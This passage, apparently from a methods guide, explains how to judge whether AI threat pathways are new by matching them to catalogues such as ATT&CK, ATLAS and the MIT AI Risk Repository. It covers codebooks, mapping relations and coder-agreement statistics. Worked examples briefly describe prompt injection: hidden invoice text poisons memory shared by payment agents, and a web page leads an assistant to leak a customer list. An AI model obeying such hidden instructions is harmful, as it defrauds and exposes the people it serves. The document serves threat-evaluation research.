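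The Technique Inference Engine in Version 4 could distort a novelty check. It is a machine-learning model that suggests techniques likely to accompany the ones already in the diagram. Cunningham and Robbins present it as a way for analysts to fill gaps left by missing evidence, but a proposed pathway has no missing evidence to recover. If a coder accepts the suggestions, the pathway gains steps that the discovery method did not produce. Because the model was trained on reports of past threats, these steps will make the pathway look more like a known attack than it did on submission, so coders should leave the suggestions out.

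### A test for each result

*Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues, 2025) found that risk taxonomies define risks well enough. However, they give little or no guidance on deciding which risks apply to a particular use of AI, so the evaluator has to write the matching rule.

A good rule begins before anyone opens a catalogue. Someone writes the core of the pathway in one sentence, keeping only the parts without which the harm would not happen. For the invoice fraud, the core might be: "Hidden text puts a false account number into a memory that both the paying agent and the checking agent trust." The paper supplier is not in it, since any supplier would do. Coders then apply these tests:

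- *Full match (covered)*: the baseline describes every part of the core, including any connection that the harm depends on. Someone who had read only the matched entries could explain how the harm happens and would be missing nothing but names, places and products.
- *Partial match (partly covered)*: the baseline describes at least one part of the core but not all of it. The coder can name both the part that is there and the part that is missing.
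- *No match (uncovered)*: the baseline describes no part of the core. The coder has searched for each part in at least two different wordings and found only entries on the same general topic.

The invoice fraud is a partial match. The baseline has entries for the hidden text and the poisoned memory, but we assume it has none for a check that fails because it relies on that memory.

The earlier pathway in which a web page tricks an AI assistant into sending out a customer list is still a full match with ATT&CK v20. It needs two entries, but the connection between them is just that the assistant follows the hidden instruction. If the rule required one entry to cover the whole pathway, almost nothing could be a full match with ATT&CK, because each of its entries is a single action.

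Whether a coder finds a full match depends heavily on what the core sentence includes. A coder who wrote "A fraudster tricks an AI agent into sending money" would find one easily, while a coder who included the paper supplier might find none. It helps if different people write the sentence and do the matching, and if the discovery team confirms that the sentence contains what it thought was important. Two coders can still apply the tests differently, so the evaluator has to measure their agreement.

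### Exact, broader and merely related

People who combine databases have a more detailed vocabulary for imperfect matches. In *A Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings (SSSOM)*, Matentzoglu, Balhoff and colleagues (2022) set out a standard table format in which each row links one item to another and states how the two are related. They developed it because many published mappings only list matching terms in two columns, without indicating whether a match is exact or loose. Most of their examples come from biology and medicine.

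The table below lists the five relations that matter here. Each is read from the pathway to the catalogue. The examples are invented entries for the first step of the invoice fraud.

| Relation | Meaning | Example of a catalogue entry |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Both are the same thing | Hidden text in an invoice makes a payment agent change an account number |
| Close | They are nearly the same thing | Hidden text in a purchase order makes a payment agent change an account number |
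| Broad | The entry is more general | Hidden text in a document makes an AI system follow an attacker's instructions |
| Narrow | The entry is more specific | Hidden text in an invoice makes one named accounting product change an account number |
| Related | The entry is a different kind of thing with a direct connection | AI agents cannot reliably tell instructions from data |

Whether a match is broad or narrow depends on its direction. In an example from Matentzoglu and colleagues, a match from "Red Delicious" to "Apple" is broad because apples include more than one variety. The reverse match would be narrow. A coder who mixes up the columns will report a general entry as a specific one.

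"Close" causes trouble as well. Mapping Commons' *How to pick the right mapping predicates*, a guide from the project that maintains SSSOM, calls it hazy and advises against using it in practice, because almost any match is close if the word is taken literally. In threat mapping, coders can usually ask instead whether the difference affects the core. Changing an invoice to a purchase order does not, so that entry would count towards a full match.

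"Broad" is the hardest relation to handle because its value depends on what the mapping is for. Mapping Commons ranks broad matches with exact ones as the most valuable for combining data. For example, a broad match lets a database search for apples return the record for Gala apples. But if any broad match counts when judging novelty, every pathway is already covered, because every AI threat is a special case of "harm from AI".

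A reasonable test is whether the broader entry describes how the harm happens. The entry about hidden text in documents fully covers that step because it describes the method used, and an invoice is a kind of document. "Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation" doesn't describe how the harm happens, so it shouldn't count as describing any part of the core.

Mapping Commons also recommends using "broad" only when both items belong to the same category. Gala apples can have a broad match to apples but not to apple trees. By the same rule, an attack step can have a broad match to a more general attack but not to a heading for harms.

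Published mappings don't always follow it. Eticas, a company that audits AI systems, has linked its own list of AI risks to the MIT domains and subdomains. It gives its category "Reliability" a broad match to the MIT domain "Misinformation", which would mean that every reliability problem is a kind of misinformation. Yet Eticas's definition of reliability includes infrastructure failure and loss of connectivity, neither of which misinforms anyone. The same mapping gives "Reliability" a close match to "Lack of capability or robustness", which is far more convincing. Someone who used the mapping to fill in a coverage table without reading the definitions would mark the wrong domain as covered.

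IBM uses SSSOM on a larger scale in its AI Risk Atlas, a catalogue of AI risks with its own categories. Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk Atlas*, adopted the standard so that links between their risks and other organisations' lists would have a stated meaning. The atlas's page on hallucination, where a model produces false content, shows why this is useful, because it lists two "related risks" without saying how they are related. "Confabulation", from the US standards agency NIST, is more or less another word for hallucination. OWASP's "Overreliance" is about people trusting a model too much. A coder should accept the first as a match for a pathway about false output and reject the second, but the page presents them in the same way.

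*Risk Atlas Nexus* (Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes software that grew out of the atlas and links nine lists of AI risks, including MIT's. A match in one list leads to candidates in the others, which can save an evaluator a lot of searching, but the evaluator still has to judge each one. In IBM's *Preparing taxonomy mappings*, a guide for people adding their own lists, the sample file gives "Harmful output" as a related match for "Violent Crimes". That link is sensible for browsing, but "Harmful output" is too broad to describe a particular violent crime. The guide also has functions that propose matches automatically, and it calls human verification of the results essential.

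Each SSSOM row links one item to one other item, so the format suits individual steps and attributes better than combinations of them. An evaluator who stores results this way should add a separate row for the verdict on the whole pathway, with a comment naming any missing connection. Otherwise the file, like a list of techniques, won't show whether the pathway as a whole has a match.

Careful matching is also slow. From experience, Mapping Commons estimates 10 to 30 minutes for a match that must be almost certainly right, and 10 to 100 seconds for a person to confirm a computer's suggestion. Splitting 40 pathways into four parts each gives 160 matches, which would take about 27 to 80 hours to make carefully or about half an hour to four and a half hours to confirm quickly. A sensible compromise is to confirm the individual steps quickly and reserve careful work for the verdicts on whole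 pathways, because the evaluator will report those.

### Absent, out of scope or too vague

A blank row is ambiguous because, as Matentzoglu and colleagues note, a missing match can mean that someone considered and rejected it or that nobody looked. According to Mapping Commons' *The SSSOM data model*, the current version of the standard has a special value, "NoTermFound", for stating that an item has no match in a named source. The file can also give the source's version, so another coder can check a claim such as "NoTermFound in ATLAS data v5.0.0".

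Even that label is too broad. In *Expressing "Out of Scope" where the source concept is out of scope*, the GitHub user tompollard described a project to match laboratory terms from a hospital database to LOINC, a standard vocabulary for medical tests. Many of the terms were junk that made no sense to match. The team wanted to keep them in the file and asked for an "OutOfScope" label, which it considered more informative than "NoTermFound".

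That request combines two problems that threat coders should keep apart. A meaningless term has no match because nobody can tell what it refers to. A term can also be perfectly clear and belong in a different catalogue. Coders who find no match for a pathway therefore need three labels:

- *Absent*: the pathway is clear and on the catalogue's subject, but no entry describes it. An example would be a new way of stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that ATLAS lacks.
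- *Out of scope*: the pathway is clear, but the catalogue's editors would not add it however much evidence they had. The hospital triage model that works worse for some patients is out of scope for ATT&CK, for example.
- *Too vague*: the coder can't identify a cause, a mechanism or a harm. "AI agents could destabilise finance" is an example.

Only the absent pathways are candidates for novelty. Coders should check for vagueness first, because they can't judge the scope of a pathway they don't understand. A vague pathway can go back to the discovery team once for clarification, but the coder shouldn't supply the missing mechanism, because they would then be coding their own idea.

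An imagined intrusion technique fits ATT&CK's subject but is not yet eligible for an entry, because ATT&CK requires observed attacks. It is best to label such a technique absent and note this requirement. Labelling it out of scope would exclude most of what a discovery method is supposed to find.

When the baseline includes several catalogues, a pathway is out of scope only if it is out of scope for all of them. The result for the triage pathway therefore depends on the MIT repository.

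### A model codebook entry

The entry for "partly covered" needs the most careful wording, since coders will be tempted to use that label whenever they are unsure. A short version could read as follows.

| Field | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Code | Partly covered |
| Definition | The baseline describes at least one part of the pathway's core but not all of it. |
| Use when | You can cite an entry for one part and state in a sentence what is missing. |
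| Do not use when | The only match names a topic or an outcome without explaining how it happens (use "uncovered"), or the only thing missing is a name, place, industry or product (use "covered"). |
| Example | Invoice fraud. Found: hidden instructions and poisoned agent memory. Missing: the check on payments relies on the same poisoned memory. |
| Record | Catalogue and version; entry; relation (exact, close, broad, narrow or related); missing part; words searched. |
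| If unsure | Choose the lower level of coverage and flag the pathway for discussion. |

The last instruction suits a team looking for overlooked dangers. A buyer who is mainly worried about false claims of novelty could reverse it.

### Strict and loose coverage

Suppose coders finish 40 pathways and find 22 full matches, 12 partial matches and 6 with no match. Under a strict rule, only full matches count as covered:

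22 / 40 = 55%

Under a loose rule, partial matches count too:

(22 + 12) / 40 = 85%

Both figures use the same pathways and baseline, so the 30-point gap comes entirely from the 12 partial matches, one of which is the invoice fraud. If an evaluator publishes only "85% covered", readers will think that 6 pathways might contain something new, when as many as 18 could.

The choice of rule can even reverse a comparison between two discovery methods. Suppose a second method also produces 40 pathways.

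| | Full | Partial | None | Strict coverage | Loose coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 22 | 12 | 6 | 55% | 85% |
| Method B | 28 | 2 | 10 | 70% | 75% |

Method A looks more original under the strict rule because less of its output counts as covered, while Method B looks more original under the loose rule. Both impressions are partly right, since Method A mostly finds new variations on known threats, and Method B repeats known threats more often but also produces more pathways with no match. Giving each partial match half credit yields 70% for A and 72.5% for B, which hides the difference almost completely. Publishing the three counts is better because readers can then apply the rule that suits them.

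The pathways with no match also affect the denominator. If one of Method A's six is out of scope and another is too vague, only four are absent. Dropping the other two raises strict coverage to 22 of 38, or 58%, and loose coverage to 34 of 38, or 89%. Either denominator is defensible if the evaluator states it. Keeping all 40 prevents a method from improving its record by producing vague pathways that coders then discard.

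### The Preparedness Framework mapping

A published mapping to the MIT subdomains shows how much a result can depend on the rule. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined the policy in which OpenAI sets out the dangerous capabilities it will track most closely. The April 2025 version prioritises evaluating three areas: biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Coggins and colleagues mapped these priorities to the 24 subdomains, found that the framework asks for some evaluation in three of them, and concluded that it deprioritises evaluation of the other 21.

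Their figure of 12.5% (3 of 24) is not comparable with a coverage rate of 55%. It is the share of the catalogue's 24 categories that a document addresses. The coverage rates above, as in the 40-pathway example, are the share of a list of threats that the catalogue contains.

Coggins and colleagues don't state a test for when a priority matches a subdomain, and they report no second coder. Their table implies a loose rule that a subdomain counts if the framework includes a request to evaluate any of its risks. Their notes are detailed enough to try other rules.

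| Rule for counting a subdomain | Subdomains | Share of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| The framework requests evaluation of all the risks in it | 0 | 0% |
| Some evaluation, with each priority filed under one subdomain only | 2 | 8% |
| Some evaluation (the published result) | 3 | 12.5% |
| Some evaluation or some research | 6 | 25% |

The strictest rule gives zero because all three matches are partial. For example, the framework only partly matches the subdomain for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. It calls for evaluations of cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, but only for research on nuclear and radiological ones. It includes neither for lethal autonomous weapons or high-yield explosives.

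The count falls to two if each priority can match only one subdomain, which is how the MIT team classified its own risks. Cybersecurity and the biological and chemical priority share a subdomain. Self-improvement matches the other two, dangerous capabilities and governance failure, so one of those matches would have to be dropped. Governance failure is the weaker match. The MIT definition is about regulation and oversight failing to keep pace with AI, while the passage in OpenAI's framework is about AI progress outpacing the company's current oversight practices. A strict coder might consider the two related but not count them as a match.

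Counting research as well as evaluation adds three more subdomains: competitive dynamics, AI pursuing its own goals, and lack of capability or robustness. The match with competitive dynamics is odd. The MIT category covers AI developers racing each other and releasing unsafe systems, while the relevant part of OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its safeguards, under several conditions, if a competitor releases a dangerous system. Coggins and colleagues point out that this makes OpenAI more tolerant of risk. The framework and the category share a topic, but if a match required the framework to help control the risk, this one would fail, leaving five subdomains.

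The main conclusion, that OpenAI's priorities are narrow compared with the MIT taxonomy, holds even under the most generous rule, which leaves 18 of the 24 subdomains without a request for evaluation or research. The exact figure of 21 depends on a few doubtful matches.

The figure also covers only one document. The framework allows OpenAI to evaluate other risks, and Coggins and colleagues note that the company tested its o3 and o4-mini models for hallucinations, fairness, bias and several other problems outside the framework's priorities. An evaluator who also mapped those tests would find more of the 24 subdomains covered under any rule except the strictest.

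## Agreement between human coders and the errors that remain

Two coders who use the same codebook and catalogues to classify the same 200 pathways will still disagree about some of them. The more they disagree, the more the coverage figure depends on who did the coding. Their disagreement doesn't show which coder was right, so an evaluator also has to estimate how many pathways the coders got wrong and how those mistakes change the coverage figure.

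### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Raw agreement is the share of pathways that both coders classified the same way. Suppose two coders produce the results below, where "covered" includes partly covered to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Coder B: uncovered | Coder B: covered |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: uncovered | 6 | 7 |
| Coder A: covered | 7 | 180 |

The coders agreed on 186 of 200 pathways, or 93%, mostly because they called 180 of them covered. Of the 20 pathways that at least one coder called uncovered, they agreed on only 6.

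Luck alone could produce most of the 93%. Each coder called 13 pathways uncovered, which is 6.5% of the list. If each had picked 13 at random without reading anything, both would have said "covered" for about 87.4% of the list (0.935 × 0.935) and "uncovered" for about 0.4% (0.065 × 0.065). They would have agreed on almost 88%. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the coders actually achieved:

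kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

kappa = (0.93 − 0.8785) / (1 − 0.8785) = 0.42

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

The same 14 disagreements would give a kappa of 0.86 if the coders had agreed on 93 uncovered pathways and 93 covered ones. A low kappa therefore doesn't prove that the coders were careless, and comparing kappas from lists with very different shares of uncovered pathways is misleading. The 0.42 still matters because analysts are going to read the remainder, and these two coders disagree about most of what belongs in it.

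Agreement was much lower for "uncovered" than for "covered". The two coders used "uncovered" 26 times in total, and in 12 of those cases (46%) the other coder had also used it. The figure for "covered" was 96%.

A kappa for a rare category is also imprecise. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval around this one runs from about 0.13 to 0.71, so 200 pathways are too few to tell poor agreement from fairly good agreement.

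Plain kappa suits two coders who both sort every pathway into unordered categories. The three results here are ordered from covered to partly covered to uncovered, so confusing covered with uncovered is a bigger mistake than confusing covered with partly covered. Weighted kappa gives bigger mistakes more weight. With quadratic weights, a common choice, the bigger mistake counts four times as much as the smaller one.

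Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible. It works with any number of coders, with ordered or unordered categories, and with pathways that some of the coders skipped:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For the table above, alpha is 0.43, almost the same as kappa. If a team of five divides the pathways among themselves with some overlap, they should use alpha, because Cohen's kappa measures agreement between only two coders at a time.

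### Measured agreement on ATT&CK coding

The closest evidence on how well coders agree comes from researchers who label reports of real intrusions with ATT&CK techniques, usually to train or test software.

In *CTI2TTP* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), two annotators independently labelled every sentence in 150 reports with the techniques present. They reached a kappa of 0.76 before a third annotator settled the disagreements. All three had experience in the field, read a 20-page guide, and had to label at least 80% of 30 test sentences correctly. They then practised on five reports, and anyone whose kappa fell below 0.60 received feedback before starting the main annotation.

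The study design leaves out some of the hardest decisions. Annotators recorded only parent techniques, so they never had to choose between sub-techniques. Cheng and colleagues also selected reports that described a concrete attack in enough technical detail to label. Many proposed pathways would not qualify, since a discovery method may produce only two sentences about an attack that has never happened.

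Three kinds of sentence caused most of the disagreement, and each has a counterpart in threat mapping:

- Some sentences described two actions, and annotators differed over which was the main one. Splitting pathways into steps should reduce this problem.
- Some described only the effect of a technique. For example, a sentence might mention that malware was still there after a restart without explaining how. Annotators differed over whether that was enough to justify a label.
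- Some named the attacker's goal but not the method, such as stealing data. One annotator would choose the likeliest technique while another would leave the sentence blank. A mapping codebook can send such pathways back as too vague.

Ryan, Noor and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports*, reached a mean kappa of 0.68 across 114 techniques. They took 2,076 sentences from 83 incident reports and labelled them in six phases:

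1. Two annotators labelled separate sets of 41 and 42 reports, choosing from 211 techniques.
2. They cross-labelled a random 10% sample of 195 sentences and calculated kappa for each technique.
3. They went back over 981 sentences with low agreement, meaning a kappa below 0.7.
4. They cross-labelled 98 of the relabelled sentences to check that kappa had improved.
5. They resolved the remaining conflicts in a meeting.
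6. They merged the results into one dataset.

The 0.68 measures agreement after this relabelling, so two people coding the reports for the first time would probably agree less. It also comes from samples, and because the annotators started with different reports, many final labels rest on one person's judgement.

The average covers 114 techniques, and kappa was below the team's own threshold of 0.7 for 49 of them (43%). Fifty-six techniques, perhaps including some of those 49, appeared five times or fewer in the whole dataset, and 27 of these appeared only once. A random tenth of the sentences would often contain no example of such a technique. If neither annotator uses a label in the sample, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. The estimates for about half the techniques must therefore rest on very few sentences. A mapping team would face the same difficulty if it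 calculated a separate kappa for each entry in a catalogue.

*A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (Das, Banik and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset that links attackers' actions to ATT&CK techniques in STIX, a standard format for sharing threat data. Two researchers independently checked 147 of these links, from 25 randomly chosen reports, and marked each one supported, partially supported or unsupported.

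| | Second researcher: supported | Partially supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| First researcher: supported | 113 | 3 | 3 |
| Partially supported | 3 | 13 | 2 |
| Unsupported | 3 | 1 | 6 |

The researchers agreed on 132 of the 147 links, or 90%, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.67. Their table has the same weakness as the invented one. At least one researcher called 15 links unsupported, but they agreed on only 6 of those. After discussing the results, Das and colleagues dropped 9 links and changed 25. These 34 corrections make up 23% of the sample, and their number equals the number of links that at least one researcher had not marked as fully supported.

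This design can find wrong links but not missing ones, because the researchers judged only the techniques already in the dataset. They also saw an answer before forming their own, which may have pushed them towards agreeing with it and with each other. Similarly, a threat-mapping study that asked coders only whether proposed matches were acceptable would not measure how many matches the original coder had overlooked.

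The choice of what to count matters as much as the choice of statistic. *CTI-HAL* (Della Penna, Parracino and colleagues, 2025) reports a mean alpha of 0.70 for two annotators who labelled the same reports about APT29, a hacking group, calculated only from passages that both had highlighted. In one report, one annotator highlighted 22 passages and the other 19, but only 9 to 12 of these matched, depending on how strictly the researchers compared the text. The annotators chose the same technique for 6 to 9 of the matching passages. The alpha for that report was 0.65, but if the calculation had included every passage that either annotator highlighted, they would have agreed on both passage and technique in only about 19% to 31% of cases.

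An evaluator could make the same mistake by measuring agreement only on pathways that both coders matched to an entry. That would exclude every case where one coder found an entry and the other found none, which is the disagreement that matters most.

Training seems to make a large difference. In *AnnoCTR*, Lange, Müller and colleagues (2024) compared the person who had labelled their whole dataset with a security professional who had five years' experience but no time for extended training. Their lists of techniques for nine documents had an average F1 score of 54%. F1 is twice the number of shared items divided by the combined length of the two lists, so at 54%, coders who each listed ten techniques would share five or six. Lange and colleagues don't consider this a proper agreement study and think more training would have raised the score.

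In the 2026 studies, trained annotators coding detailed reports of real attacks reached agreement of 0.67 to 0.76. All three teams call this "substantial", using a 1977 scale that doesn't account for how rare a category is. A mapping team has little reason to expect better, since the pathways it maps will usually be shorter, less certain and less familiar.

### Single coders in the MIT repository

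The MIT repository has no comparable figure for its categories. Slattery and colleagues explain that one person extracted each risk from its source and another coded it, discussing it with the team where relevant. They acknowledge that this could introduce errors and subjective bias.

The AI Risk Repository paper reports agreement for document screening, which came before the risks were classified. Two people screened the same 23 search results and agreed on 21 of them, or 91%. They also screened a tenth of the full documents twice, with complete agreement. These results show how consistently people chose documents for the repository, but not whether two people would file a risk from those documents under the same heading.

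Searching the whole database can find misfiled risks, but not those overlooked by the person reading the source. A known pathway may therefore look new. Before calling an important pathway new, it is worth checking the two or three source documents most likely to mention it.

An evaluator who relies on the subdomains could test them by having two coders each assign a subdomain to the same 100 random records, with the MIT codes hidden, and comparing their choices with each other and with the MIT team's. This would take perhaps a day or two and would give an error estimate that nobody has now.

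Agreement is probably harder to reach on social harms than on attack steps. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues) describes how annotators classified real cases of harm from AI, including intangible harms that depend on social norms. Better definitions, examples and procedures reduced the variation between annotators but did not eliminate it, partly because people bring their own cultural and personal experience to the task. Two coders may easily agree that an attacker stole a password and still differ over whether a chatbot's remark demeaned someone. A mapping that includes both attack steps and social harms should report agreement on each separately.

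### Agreement on categories and agreement on coverage

All these studies measure whether people chose or accepted the same labels. An evaluator needs to know whether coders agree that a catalogue already contains a pathway. Coders can agree on the labels and disagree on that question, or the reverse.

| Pathway | Coder A | Coder B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent invoices corrupt a memory that several agents share | Multi-agent risks; covered | Multi-agent risks; partly covered |
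| A criminal clones a head teacher's voice to collect money for an invented trip | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation; covered | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; covered |

The coders agree on the category for the invoice fraud but not on the result, and the reverse is true for the cloned voice. If an evaluator reported only agreement on categories, readers would not see the disagreement about the invoice fraud, which is the pathway that might contain something new.

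A related problem affects software that watches computers for signs of intrusion. In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024) found that two products which cover the same technique don't consistently detect the same real threats. People can agree on a technique's name while having different attacks in mind, because techniques are broad.

Another limitation of the labelled intrusion reports is that even a perfect kappa would not show that people can recognise a new technique. Ryan and colleagues assigned no technique to 795 of their 2,076 sentences. Most of these probably describe background or consequences, but a sentence about an attack method missing from ATT&CK would also be among them, because the dataset has no separate label for such methods.

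Calculating agreement on the result for the whole pathway is the practical choice. Agreement on entries is also worth reporting because it shows whether coders who both said "covered" had the same match in mind. If the coders cite different entries for most of the covered pathways, at least some of the matches are probably weak.

### When both coders are wrong

Two coders can make the same mistake, and their agreement then raises kappa. For example, both may search for "fake invoices" when the catalogue uses another term, or both may follow a codebook rule that accepts matches too easily.

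This probably happened to some degree in TRAM, a widely used set of sentences labelled with ATT&CK techniques. Cheng and colleagues reviewed 21 of its 150 reports and describe two systematic kinds of error. Some sentences had technique labels but described only background or ordinary system activity. Others clearly described a technique but had no label, usually because the writer had paraphrased it and the original annotation had relied mostly on keywords. Two people who relied on keywords would agree almost every time and both miss the paraphrases.

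For example, a report might describe malware that adds itself to the Windows registry to run again after a restart. ATT&CK lists this technique as Boot or Logon Autostart Execution, a name that shares almost no words with the description. Two coders who searched the technique names for "registry" and "restart" could both conclude that the behaviour was new.

The MIT coding rules can also produce shared errors. Coders took each risk as its source presented it, so a phrase such as "the model generates" could lead them to record the AI system as the cause even when the authors ultimately blamed its developers. A second coder following the same rule would probably repeat the error.

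Discussion between coders can raise agreement without making the results much more accurate. In *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026), experts scored material for a study of web attack payloads, the malicious input that attackers send to websites. Kappa between pairs of experts for the total score rose from 0.22–0.41 to 0.93–0.97 after they calibrated their judgements. When a fourth expert rechecked the scores, the intraclass correlation, a related measure of agreement for numerical ratings, was 0.85. In a separate validation set, the intraclass correlation was 0.72 and 0.74 for two batches after calibration, but 0.59 when the fourth expert checked them.

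Some of the improvement was probably real, since the experts had to agree on what the scores meant. The fourth expert's lower results suggest that the other three had also learned one another's habits. An evaluator should therefore report the agreement measured before the coders discuss anything, and give the results to someone who was not in the discussion.

Measuring accuracy requires pathways with known answers. In each annotator's work, Cheng and colleagues hid 15 sentences whose correct labels three senior annotators had verified. They reviewed the annotator's whole batch again if the annotator got fewer than 85% of these sentences right.

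A mapping team can build a similar test. The team can reword an existing catalogue entry to create a pathway that is known to be covered. For an uncovered pathway, it can delete an entry from the coders' copy of the baseline, check that no other entry describes it, and rewrite it as a pathway. The coders shouldn't know which pathways are tests. Test pathways may be easier to code than real ones because they come from entries that an editor has already written clearly, so the results are likely to overstate the coders' accuracy slightly.

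### How errors change the count

Tests of this kind give two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of truly uncovered pathways that the coders mark as uncovered. Specificity is the share of truly covered pathways that they mark as covered. Suppose 10 of 200 pathways are truly uncovered, and coding has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. On average, the results would be:

| | Truly uncovered | Truly covered | Total |
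|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as uncovered | 8 | 9.5 | 17.5 |
| Marked as covered | 2 | 180.5 | 182.5 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

The evaluator would report 8.75% of the pathways as uncovered when the true share is 5%. More than half of the pathways reported as uncovered would be known threats, even though the coders were right about 95% of the covered pathways. Covered pathways outnumber uncovered ones 19 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces more mistakes than a large error rate among the uncovered ones.

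Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. They can correct the estimate with the Rogan-Gladen formula. It starts from the fact that the marked pathways are a mixture of correct and false ones:

marked share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (marked share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

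true share = (0.0875 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0375 / 0.75 = 5%

The formula recovers the 10 uncovered pathways only because the example uses the exact error rates, which a real team would have to estimate. If coders correctly mark 95 of 100 covered test pathways, the 95% interval for specificity is about 89% to 98%. At 98%, the corrected number of uncovered pathways is 17. At 89%, it is negative, which means false alarms alone could account for the entire remainder. The evaluator would have to report an estimate of 10 with a range from 0 to 17.

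Errors in estimating sensitivity affect the corrected number less here. If coders find 16 of 20 uncovered test pathways, the interval for sensitivity is about 56% to 94%, and the corrected number is 15 at the low end and about 8 at the high end. When most pathways are likely to be covered, the team should therefore include more covered test pathways than uncovered ones.

The correction also doesn't identify which pathways are wrong. An analyst still has to read 17 or 18 pathways, about 8 of which are new. A second coder can help find the errors. The table below assumes that the two coders have the same error rates and make mistakes independently.

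| Rule for the remainder | Pathways in it | Truly uncovered | Share truly uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coder decides | 17.5 | 8.0 | 46% |
| Both coders must say "uncovered" | 6.9 | 6.4 | 93% |
| Either coder says "uncovered" | 28.1 | 9.6 | 34% |

A team looking for overlooked dangers should keep every pathway that either coder marks, then have a specialist remove the known ones. A buyer who wants a short list of reliable claims could require both coders to agree, but would lose more than a third of the new pathways. In practice, the difference between the two rules will be smaller, because coders tend to find the same pathways difficult.

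These two coders would have a kappa of only about 0.33, even though they would classify 80% of the uncovered pathways and 95% of the covered ones correctly. Kappa alone is a poor guide to accuracy when so few pathways are new.

### Rechecking covered pathways

Suppose one coder marks 18 pathways as uncovered, 8 correctly and 10 wrongly, and a specialist rechecks only those 18 and corrects all 10 mistakes. The report now lists 8 uncovered pathways. It still omits 2 uncovered pathways that the coder missed, because they are among the 182 marked as covered, which the specialist did not recheck.

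Rechecking only the remainder can lower the number of uncovered pathways but not raise it. It also can't provide an estimate of sensitivity, because the specialist learns that 8 of the 18 were new but not how many others the coder missed.

The team therefore has to recode some of the covered pathways, and it should choose them at random. The sample needs to be fairly large because misses are rare. With 2 misses among 182 pathways, a random sample of 50 has a 52% chance of containing neither, and a sample of 100 has a 20% chance. A sample of 50 with no misses would still be compatible with as many as 9 among the 182.

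With only 182 pathways, it may be best to spend a few days recoding them all. If that would take too long, the specialist can recode every pathway whose only match is a broad repository record, plus a random sample of the rest. Suppose 40 pathways have only a broad match, and the specialist recodes those and 50 of the other 142, finding one miss in each group. The miss among the 40 counts once, because the specialist checked the whole group. The other counts 2.84 times, because each sampled pathway represents 142 / 50 = 2.84 pathways. The estimated total is 3.84 misses, or about 4.

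The specialist doing the recheck shouldn't know the original results, because someone given a pile labelled "covered" will expect to find matches in it. Mixing the marked and unmarked pathways removes that clue. The specialist should also search the catalogues afresh, because seeing the entry that the original coder cited can make a weak match look convincing.

This procedure assumes the specialist is correct. Two specialists could separately code the few pathways that decide the result and explain any remaining disagreement in writing.

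### What to report about coding quality

A coverage report should let readers see how the coders performed without making them trust a single statistic. An entry for the 200 pathways at the start of this section could look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Coders | Two security analysts who took no part in the discovery, after ten practice pathways |
| Double coding | Both coded all 200 pathways independently |
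| Results before discussion | Both uncovered: 6. One coder only: 14. Both covered: 180. Kappa 0.42 |
| Known-answer test | Correct on 16 of 20 uncovered and 95 of 100 covered test pathways |
| Recheck | A specialist who did not know the results recoded all 20 marked pathways and a random 60 of the other 180, and found 11 and 1 uncovered |
| Estimated total | 14 uncovered, with a 95% range of 12 to 24 |
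| Choice of catalogue entry | Second coding not collected |

The estimated total is the 11 pathways the specialist confirmed plus three for the one miss found in the sample, which is scaled up by 180 / 60. The range is wide because one miss in a sample of 60 leaves a lot of uncertainty about the other 120. Reporting only the 11 confirmed pathways would look more precise but leave out the misses.

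The last row follows a useful practice. *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* puts "Not collected" in its table of agreement statistics wherever nobody independently labelled the data a second time, and notes that this doesn't mean zero agreement. Readers can then tell unchecked decisions from those on which the coders disagreed. The subdomains in the MIT repository would need the same note.

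The evaluator should also publish the coding sheet, with each coder's original result, the entry they cited and a sentence explaining the match. Paeth and colleagues describe an incident taxonomy that already stores source passages and the annotator's reasons next to each label, and records whether a fact is known or only potential. With these details, a reader who doubts one of the 180 covered pathways can look up the entry and decide whether it describes the same threat.

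## Coding by language models

A language model can compare 200 pathways with three catalogues in a few hours and repeat the comparison whenever a catalogue changes. In published tests, models sort threats into a few broad categories about as consistently as people do, but they are often much less accurate at matching text to detailed entries. Few of these tests measure whether a model returns "none" when nothing in the catalogue fits, which is the ability a novelty check depends on most.

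### The coding steps

A typical pipeline has six steps:

1. Give the model the codebook and the definition of each category or entry.
2. Search the catalogue for the entries most likely to match the pathway, and show the model their full text.
3. Ask for the matching entry or "none", with the wording that justifies the match and any part of the pathway that the entry leaves out.
4. Run the same request several times.
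5. Keep the answer that most runs give.
6. Compare the results with labels that people assigned without seeing the model's answers.

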